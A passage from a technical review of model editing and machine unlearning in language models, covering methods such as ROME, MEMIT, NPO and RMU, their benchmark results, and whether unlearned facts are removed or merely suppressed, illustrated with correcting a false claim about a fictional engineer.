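They also used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches each time. The first batch worked well until later batches disrupted it, and those later batches were less successful from the start. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these two problems in models that process images as well as text. After a long sequence of edits, fine-tuned models did much better on the latest quarter of the edits than on the earliest quarter, which points to forgetting. WISE did about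 equally badly on both, which suggests that its edits interfered with one another. Every method tested declined sharply within 50 edits.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that, with earlier methods, scores on tasks unrelated to the edited facts also fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated.

### How an edit distorts related facts

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* offers an explanation from a deliberately simple case. The researchers trained a two-layer model on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. A fact might be that one entity lies two places clockwise from another. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle, and its hidden states formed rings that matched the circles.

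They then used ROME to correct facts that the model had got wrong, but its recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average, including on facts unrelated to the correction. When they inserted false facts, the damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one. Moving an answer by one place around its circle lowered recall by about 2 points on facts that ROME should have left alone, and moving it by two places lowered it by about 67.

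To measure the distortion, they put the distances between all pairs of entities' hidden states into a matrix, D before the edit and D* after it, and calculated

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, so that the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the last entity to position 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3, and R is √2/√6, or about 0.58. In the experiment, R was about fifteen times as high for false facts four places away as for those one place away. The other editing methods they tried showed the same relationship between distance and distortion.

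A similar pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states for the months also form a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as "August comes eight months after January." The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test.

They don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss of accuracy. The invented world is also unusually interconnected, since one fact about a circle constrains many others. Maran's role at a single trial is probably connected to fewer facts. But an edit can also affect facts that are logically unrelated to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that such side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space, which need not match the connections people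 see.

### What later methods recover

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to certain directions in the weight matrices. A matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and they found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most amplified ones. Efficacy and general performance fell as repeated edits disturbed these directions. Their remedy, REVIVE, protects the directions and can be added to existing editing methods. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, adding it improved efficacy and preserved much more of the models' general ability.

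Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, instead look for the small circuit of components involved in each fact and edit only that. Their edited models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after 3,000 edits, while models edited with rival methods got steadily worse.

Better engineering therefore seems able to at least postpone collapse. AlphaEdit also did this, as did the order-independent version of MEMIT from Liu and colleagues. But that version of MEMIT still failed on about half of the COUNTERFACT paraphrases, so keeping a model usable seems easier than making its edits generalise.

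### How scoring inflated the results

Yang and colleagues also investigated why single edits had scored so well in earlier work. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used only those the tested model got wrong. Each edit started from the original model, so damage could not accumulate. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

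The scoring caused most of the difference. This table gives efficacy on the same edits to Llama 3 8B under both kinds of scoring:

| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The realistic test differed from the usual one in four ways. It put an instruction before the question. It made the model continue from its own words instead of the correct preceding tokens. It let the answer run until the model stopped, instead of cutting it to the length of the right answer. It also had a second model judge the whole answer, whereas the usual test counts matching tokens.

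Cutting answers short hid many errors. With the other three conditions realistic, ROME scored 78.3% on a sample of 3,000 questions when answers were cut short and 55.6% when the model could finish them. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen.

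The average of 38.5% understates the better editing methods because GRACE and WISE pull it down. Adding an instruction before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with lenient scoring. This sensitivity to wording probably explains why GRACE came first on efficacy in HalluEditBench and last here. The ROME results are more relevant to a single correction like Maran's, and they suggest that the edit would probably work but might well fail.

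Editing researchers have since adopted some of these stricter conditions, and GLIME's edits mostly worked even in freely generated answers. Some of the failures also look fixable, because the model learned the fact and gave the right answer but kept generating text after it.

### Negation and shortcuts

Even a freely generated answer can be right only because the model has learned to produce one word whenever it sees another. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this with prompts to which the new answer would be wrong. After one edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, they had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

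Nine methods were tested after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after editing with AlphaEdit. A model that had learned the new fact should score high in the first column of numbers and low in the second.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
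| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Conversely, when Liu and colleagues edited in statements such as "her mother tongue is *not* English", the model still gave the rejected answer to 83.0% of the plain Multi-Counterfact prompts.

This happens partly because these methods act at the last token of the subject's name, and the model processes text from left to right. Its hidden state at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit pushes the output towards "English" in both cases, and the rest of the model has to correct for the "not".

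Liu and colleagues also asked models to judge whether the edited statements were true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the Multi-Counterfact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly.

They conclude that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets, and that editing may rely on shortcuts rather than meaning. The first claim is too strong, because on Wiki-Counterfact the methods rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt. The main comparisons leave out the unedited model, which might also have completed the sentence about Darrieux with "French". Some of the failures may therefore reflect a general weakness with negation, or damage from 2,000 edits. The true-or-false results are harder to dismiss, although they also come from heavily edited models.

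It is safer to state the correction about Maran positively, with "witness" as the edit's target, because an edit built from "Ilse Maran was not convicted" might strengthen the link between her name and "convicted".

### What remains of the ROME hypothesis

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and edited each one at different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at the layers it identifies.

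The tracing results did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was barely more useful when the edit was meant to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

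Edits to many facts worked even though tracing had placed those facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. ROME did well at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness in general. An earlier method had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention blocks, as the location of truthfulness. Optimised edits to these heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its heads did, but edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. Editing just one head was enough for five of the 24 heads they sampled.

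Part of the ROME hypothesis still holds. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's name, and edits work better there on average than at other tokens. But a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, so the old fact may remain elsewhere in the weights.

Some newer methods therefore try to remove the old fact as they add the new one. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) calculates the change that would reinforce the old answer, sets aside the part that both answers share, and subtracts the rest from the edit. Adding this step to PMET, a relative of MEMIT, raised generalisation from 79.2% to 83.6% but lowered specificity from 75.3% to 73.3% after 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits to Llama 3 8B.

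In *Forget for Get*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) first train selected feed-forward blocks to make the old answer less probable, then train the same blocks on the new one. On Llama 2 7B and COUNTERFACT, their method scored higher than ROME on specificity (77.9% against 63.1%) but lower on generalisation (79.8% against 97.0%). Results like these can show that the new answer has become more probable relative to the old one, but not that the old one has been erased from the weights.

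## Machine unlearning: training a model to lose something

Machine unlearning only has to remove an answer, whereas model editing replaces it with another. A developer could therefore use unlearning on the false statement about Ilse Maran without knowing what she was really doing at the trial.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as removing the influence of a chosen target, and the abilities the model gained from it, while keeping the model's performance on everything else.

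### Data, capabilities and retraining

Unlearning can target data or capabilities. If an author objects to the use of a book, the developer wants a model that behaves as though the book had never been in the training set. If the target is a capability, such as explaining how to make a weapon, it doesn't matter which documents the model learned it from. Removing the data may leave the capability in place. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model may have learned about Harry Potter from blog posts and news articles as well as from the novels.

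In Maran's case, removing the influence of the mistaken newspaper story might not be enough, because other websites may have repeated it. The model may also have made up the conviction without any such story, leaving the developer with no document to remove. The developer needs the model to stop making the statement, whatever caused it.

Exact unlearning means deleting the target documents and retraining the model from scratch. This guarantees that the documents have no influence on the new model, but it takes as much computation as the original training, and someone has to find every relevant document first. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SISA that takes less computation. The developer divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. Retraining can then start from a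 copy that wasn't trained on the deleted documents. The developer has to plan for this before training, and for language models, researchers have mostly applied it to fine-tuning.

Most unlearning of language models is therefore approximate. It adjusts a finished model until the model behaves roughly like a retrained one, or at least stops producing the unwanted output.

### The forget and retain objective

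Approximate methods usually work with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Neither has to come from the original training data, so a developer can write a forget set without knowing which documents caused the fault. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = E_forget[ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ · E_retain[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

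Here x is a prompt and θ is the model's weights. The loss ℓ(y | x; θ) is −log p(y | x; θ), which is large when the model gives the response y a low probability. E is the average over a set. In the forget term, y_f is the response the developer now wants, such as "I don't know". In the retain term, y is the ordinary response. The number λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Some methods use a different retain term, which penalises any change from the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Methods differ more in the forget term, and several don't specify a new response.

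### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the same examples and goes the other way:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(y | x; θ)

where y is now the unwanted response and η sets the size of each step. The idea is to undo the training that taught the model the response.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Suppose the unwanted answer is one token with probability p. Each step pushes that token's score down with a strength proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training, the push is upwards and fades as p approaches 1. In gradient ascent, p approaches 0, so the push grows towards its maximum and stays there. The loss also has no upper limit, so the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse,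 in which the model loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) reports using gradient ascent to make OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, unlearn harmful replies. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on the forget set had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. The loss covers only the replies in the forget set, and the model could presumably still produce others. After about 1,000 batches, it answered several harmful prompts with only blank space, but it also gave nonsense replies to harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated "### Answer:" over and over.

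### Negative preference optimisation (NPO)

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent but makes the push fade. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a common form of preference training. They dropped the better response in each pair and kept the worse one, which gives the forget loss

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted response, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent has no such floor. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

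w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the response becomes less likely. The setting β controls how fast this happens:

| r | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Suppose the model first gives "convicted" a probability of 0.5, and training lowers this to 0.005, so that r is 0.01. Gradient ascent now pushes with a strength of 0.995, about twice as hard as at the start. With β = 1, NPO multiplies this strength by 0.02, so its updates become very small. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

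NPO slows the damage but doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should output instead of the unwanted response.

### "I don't know" and random hidden states

A developer can supply that instruction by pairing each question in the forget set with a refusal and training on the pairs in the usual way. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used 100 different refusals, such as "I don't know". A variant uses full preference training, with the refusal as the better response and the old answer as the worse one.

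The weakness of this approach is over-refusal. Questions about different people look much alike, so a model that learns to refuse questions about one person tends to refuse questions about others. Ordinary training on the retain set keeps the right answers to its questions probable, but does too little to stop refusals from becoming even more probable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't use a response at all. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It belongs to the family of methods that Qiu and colleagues call activation-based, because the loss compares hidden states and ignores the final output. At one chosen layer, RMU uses

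L_forget = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

averaged over the tokens of each text. Here h(x) is the hidden state in the model under training and h₀(x) is the one in the original model. The direction u is random but fixed, and c sets its length. On hazardous text, training drives the hidden states towards this meaningless target, and the later layers have little useful information left to work with. On ordinary text, it holds the hidden states where they were. The forget loss reaches zero once the hidden states arrive at the target, so it doesn't push forever as gradient ascent does. RMU suits a broad subject better than a single fact, since the developer needs a body of text whose hidden states can all be scrambled.

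### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model to see what exact unlearning would have produced. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, who cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data, with 20 questions and answers each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then use an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they fine-tune a second copy of the base model without those authors, which takes little compute and stands in for a fully retrained model.

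Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent soon reduced the model's usefulness to zero on this test, and that the model's resemblance to the retrained one improved only briefly before falling too. NPO was the first method to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled with 10%.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on TOFU. The table shows how useful the model remained after unlearning with each method, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four methods also trained on the retain set.

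| Method | 2 authors forgotten | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Preference training with refusals | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hallucination-guided unlearning | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The usefulness scores of zero exaggerate the damage, because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures and a single measure near zero pulls the whole score down. NPO kept more of the model's usefulness partly because it forgot less. With ten authors to forget, it scored 0.69 for forgetting, compared with 0.88 for gradient ascent.

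The last method in the table also looks for what to unlearn. It samples answers from the model, compares them with trusted documents, and marks the words that the documents don't support. It then traces these words to a small number of units in the feed-forward blocks and turns those units down. This could help a developer who doesn't yet know which false statements a model makes, though it needs reliable documents.

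Removing authors a few at a time was harder than removing them together. Yuan and colleagues removed 1% of the authors at a time, for up to ten rounds. The usefulness of the model trained with NPO fell to zero within a few rounds, even though NPO could remove 10% in one go. Each round had measured r against the model left by the previous round. Measuring r against the original model every time fixed the collapse, but requires the developer to keep a copy of the model that still contains the data somebody asked to have deleted.

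### Stopping a wrong answer

Yao and colleagues proposed unlearning as a direct remedy for both harmful output and hallucination, aiming to stop bad answers without supplying good ones. They argue that developers with little money should prioritize this, because one terrible reply can lose more trust than many good ones earn. The examples are also easier to collect, because users report bad answers for free and nobody has to write good ones. The customer-service firm could take a forget set from its logs.

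In later conference slides, Yao and colleagues describe three parts to each training step. The first is gradient ascent on the bad responses. The second trains the model to answer the bad prompts with randomly chosen, unrelated responses, which helps it forget and helps preserve its normal behaviour. The third keeps its probabilities on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. In the three models tested, harmful replies became much rarer, both on prompts in the forget set and on new harmful prompts.

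The method took 2% of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. The paper describes its performance as better than that of preference training, and the slides describe it as comparable. Both comparisons are based on how often the models gave harmful replies, a measure on which a blank reply scores as well as a helpful one. The 2% figure therefore covers only stopping harmful replies, while preference training had the harder aim of teaching the model to reply well.

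To reduce hallucination, Yao and colleagues put wrong answers to particular questions in the forget set. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that unlearning can reduce hallucinations, but add that hallucinations probably have several causes. They suggest unlearning the false data behind common misconceptions. This narrower use would not help much with obscure facts that a model can only guess.

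### Whether the right answer comes back

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning false data would restore the correct facts a model had learned earlier. They started with Llama 3 8B, which got 65.84% of 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people right. They then trained it on 3,000 passages written by GPT-4 that contained false versions of the facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela.

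Passages containing only false facts did little harm, lowering accuracy to 61.46%, but passages that mixed the false facts with many true ones about other subjects lowered it to 44.45%. The researchers then trained the model to unlearn the same passages, without showing it any correct facts about the 50 people.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.84% |
| After training on the mixed passages | 44.45% |
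| After gradient ascent | 38.03% |
| After NPO | 63.91% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) recovered nearly all the correct answers. Both NPO and gradient ascent made the false answers less probable, but NPO shifted the freed probability back to the correct answers, while gradient ascent spread it over other plausible ones. A model can therefore pass a test of forgetting and still answer wrongly.

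Rezaei and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that models don't store facts only as the simple keys and values that ROME assumes. But NPO may simply have cancelled the corruption. They made both the corruption and the unlearning in small matrices added to the model, so the original weights, with the correct facts, never changed. A falsehood from pretraining is spread through the same weights as everything else and would probably be harder to reverse.

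No method could undo a more thorough corruption. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five of the people, so that details about someone named John, for example, were attributed to Mandela. Accuracy on the five fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. Unlearning raised it only to 31.17% with NPO and 32.41% with gradient ascent.

### Invented software packages

The strongest result against hallucination comes from a case where software can check every answer. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name for a malicious package, which the next user who follows the model's advice will install. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) tried to make models unlearn these names in *LLM Ghostbusters*.

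The program asks the model for code, extracts the package names and looks each one up in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It then uses NPO to make invented names less probable, trains the model to repeat the real ones, and keeps the rest of the text close to what it was. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process starts again. On new prompts, 12.7% of package names were still invented after training on the original prompts alone, compared with 3.9% after six rounds of rewording.

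With the final settings, the share of invented names in a model with seven billion weights fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, compared with 7.2% for gradient ascent and 14.17% for ordinary NPO. The model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a model with 16 billion weights, the share of invented names fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

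Much of the gain came from learning rather than forgetting. Suppressing the invented names without reinforcing the real ones left the smaller model at 12.42%, and reinforcing without suppressing left it at 12.06%. Only doing both brought it below 3%. For one prompt about web frameworks, the probability of the invented packages "wsgi" and "asgi" fell while the probability of the real packages "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose.

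The test was also fairly easy, because it used 40 rewordings of the 20 programming tasks in the training set. It shows that the effect survives rewording, but not that it carries over to new tasks. The method also depends on an index of every real package, and nobody keeps an index of criminal convictions that covers every court and that a program can search.

### When unlearning causes hallucination

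Unlearning can cause a model to give false answers, even when it is meant to prevent them, if no correct answer replaces the one removed. The model still tends to answer, so it produces something else that sounds plausible. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, asked several unlearned models where an author in the TOFU benchmark was born. The original answer was Brussels, but the model unlearned with one method answered London. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO gave another author's name as "John Smith".

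Better unlearning wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the ideal model has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues examined TOFU's comparison model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, and GPT-4o judged its answers to 74% of the questions about them to be hallucinations. A method that imitated this model perfectly would therefore produce the same kind of guesses. That may be acceptable for privacy, since the model doesn't reveal the private information, but for somebody in Maran's position the model could replace one false accusation with another.

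Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a maximum-entropy method that instead trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability whenever it processes text from the forget set. The model then resembles one with random weights, which can produce neither a fluent falsehood nor a readable answer.

One proposal for developers who prefer a refusal is answer preservation, a retain term meant to prevent over-refusal. For each question in the retain set, it makes the original answer more probable and the refusal less probable. This effect strengthens as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer.

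They tried both on 20 real people about whom Llama 3 8B had memorised a lot. They used other real people as neighbours and TriviaQA to measure general knowledge. Forgetting and usefulness are each scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Forgetting | Usefulness on neighbours | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 7.4% |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.0% |
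| "I don't know" training | 0.82 | 0.00 | 24.8% |
| The same with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 33.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 48.5% |

Both remedies helped a great deal, but with a refusal, the model still lost a third of its score on TriviaQA, whose short questions resemble those in the forget set.

Tan and colleagues change the model's attention instead. They identify the tokens that carry the fact by masking each one and measuring how much the model's certainty changes. They then train small added modules to reduce attention to those tokens and slightly increase attention to the important tokens in the retain set. GPT-4 found no hallucinations in the answers to the original questions, and a rate of up to 7% when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise to them. Accuracy on the remaining authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

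When asked about the author from Brussels, this model produced the answer "Nobody knows." That is better than "London", but it is still a factual claim, and it is false if anybody does know. The method also scored only 0.17 for resemblance to the retrained model, the standard measure of good unlearning, while the method that produced the hallucination "London" scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues accept that their method suppresses information in the model's output and may leave traces of it inside the model, a problem that affects other methods too.

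### Unlearning Maran's conviction

The forget set would pair the false statement with as many kinds of prompt as the developer can think of, including direct questions, requests for a biography and requests for a list of convicted engineers. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, count an output as forgotten only if no prompt produces it. No finite list of prompts can establish that, but training on a varied forget set should at least generalise better than training on a single question. The set should also cover what follows from the conviction, such as a sentence or a criminal record.

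The retain set needs just as much care. It should include questions about the man the court did convict, the other witnesses and Maran's work as an engineer. Without them, the model might refuse to say whether anybody at the trial was guilty. The results for real people suggest that even the better methods are likely to damage some related knowledge.

Gradient ascent would be a poor choice for a model that people still want to use. NPO would probably make the model unlikely to say "convicted", but it might then say that the court acquitted her, which is also false because nobody had charged her. Training towards "I don't know" with answer preservation looks safest. The answer would be honest and would do her no harm, though anyone who asked would learn less than they would from the edited model or the court report.

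NPO might restore the right answer if the model had learned from an early report that Maran was a witness and then picked up the false claim of a conviction during later fine-tuning. But the model more likely never learned the right answer about an obscure engineer whom a local paper mentioned once. The developer would then have to supply it, for example by adding "witness" to the training examples, which would mean editing the fact as well as unlearning it.

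## Is unlearned information removed or only suppressed?

After unlearning, a model may no longer answer that a court convicted Ilse Maran. The false claim may have been removed from the weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but no longer appears in answers. The difference matters because suppressed information can often be recovered by asking in a way the developer didn't foresee or by training the model further.

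### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. It applies to questions that general knowledge can't settle, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. U removes the information if and only if

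I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Suppose the two years are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes one bit of information, and an inspector can examine the unlearned weights in any way she likes. If she names the right year 75% of the time, the weights still contain at least 0.19 bits of information about it. Removal means that no inspector could do better than chance.

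Finding the information in a model proves that it is still there, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it is gone, since a better method might succeed. Tests that look only at a model's outputs are especially easy to pass. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built models that only gave the forbidden answers lower scores. In 12 of 45 training runs, these models passed every output test in the study.

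The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and removal, at which the information in the hidden states is weaker but not gone. It places most gradient-based methods at the suppression level, where the model only stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts.

### Why a model can hold an answer it doesn't give

Most forget losses depend only on the model's output, so any change that makes the answer less probable will lower them. The feed-forward blocks offer an easy one. The output of such a block is a weighted sum

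m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The value vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the columns of W, the matrix that ROME edits. They are the same for every input, while the coefficients m₁, m₂ and so on depend on the text. Suppose v₁ makes "convicted" more probable and has a coefficient of 4 when the question is about Maran. If unlearning cuts the coefficient to 0.1, the block's push towards "convicted" falls by 97.5%, but v₁ is unchanged, so anything that raises the coefficient again brings the word back.

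*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole model. The final step, which turns hidden states into tokens, can leave almost no information in the output, but how much remains in the hidden states depends only on the earlier layers.

Training may also favour suppression because it does less damage than removal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a toy network that reports which features an input has. If features A and B share a direction in the hidden state, a linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A's. Turning down the output for B instead leaves A in place. A retain set might push a language model towards suppression for the same reason, although a toy network is weak evidence for that.

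### Putting back parts of the original model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, investigated which parts of a model unlearning changes. They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using either gradient ascent with a retain term or preference training. They then restored one type of component from the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated

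recovery = 1 − d_restored / d_unlearned

where d is the mean squared difference from the original model's next-token scores. Full recovery gives 1 and none gives 0.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention, in deep layers | above 0.4 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention and coefficients together | above 0.9 at best |

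If unlearning had erased the value vectors, restoring them should have helped, and restoring only the coefficients should have failed. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. The first half of the table supports this better than the second half, because the restored coefficients come from a run in which the original model had already recalled the answer, so they may contain part of the answer.

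Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copied in the opposite direction. They placed hidden states from the unlearned model into the original one, which can still turn them into an answer if the information is there. At each layer, b is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the right answer. For comparison, a is the fall when the hidden states come from a model that never saw the facts. The depth score is

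depth = Σ a · (b/a) / Σ a

with each ratio b/a limited to between 0 and 1, and with layers left out if a is close to zero. Suppose a is 1 at one layer and 3 at another, and b is 0.5 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, and the depth is (0.5 + 0.3)/4, or 0.2. Unlearning has made some difference at the first layer but very little at the second, where most of the information was.

Lee and colleagues applied the score to a model with one billion weights that had unlearned 20 of the invented authors in TOFU. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. These are the scores for the best version of each method, chosen without using the depth score:

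| Method | Depth |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.74 |
| Preference training with refusals | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.52 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.25 |

Training a model to answer "I don't know" leaves the most information in the model, although it looked like one of the safer choices for Maran. In one model trained this way, the depth of unlearning was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer. Unlearning might therefore go deeper for "Was Ilse Maran convicted?" than for "What was her role at the trial?"

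The same study shows how a weaker test can make suppression look like removal. One unlearned answer was "historical fiction". When Lee and colleagues tried to read it from the hidden states through the model's own output layer, 80% of the information seemed to be gone. By their score, 21% was gone, because the original model's later layers could still recover most of it from the altered states.

### Asking for the same fact in another form

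A simpler test changes the form of the question and leaves the model's internals alone. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the term Form-Dependent Bias for forgetting that works only in the form used for training. Its benchmark, ORT, tests facts about 200 famous people, whom the models learned about in pretraining. It asks for these facts in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question that the model must answer letter by letter. The table shows how much each method lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model.

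| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| "I don't know" training | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| Preference training with refusals | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| ROCR | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

The two refusal methods used question-answer pairs for training, and their effect faded as the test format became less similar. Gradient ascent and NPO used plain text, so they did about as well on fill-in-the-blank prompts as on questions. But they only made particular tokens less probable, so a model that no longer produces "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth can still choose option A in a multiple-choice question when A stands for 1947.

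After "I don't know" training, the right option still had a probability of 67.4%, compared with 71.5% before. A model that had lost the fact would still sometimes guess right, so its multiple-choice score wouldn't fall to zero, but guessing doesn't explain a probability this high.

Some of the apparent forgetting was also general damage. "I don't know" training lowered the probability of right answers to plain questions by 48.1% for people the model was supposed to remember. In another model, Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of right letter-by-letter answers by 79.5% for the people to be forgotten, but also by 71.6% for the people to be remembered.

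*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly suppresses the sentence pattern of an answer and leaves the key word, such as an author's name, largely intact.

### Paraphrases and related facts

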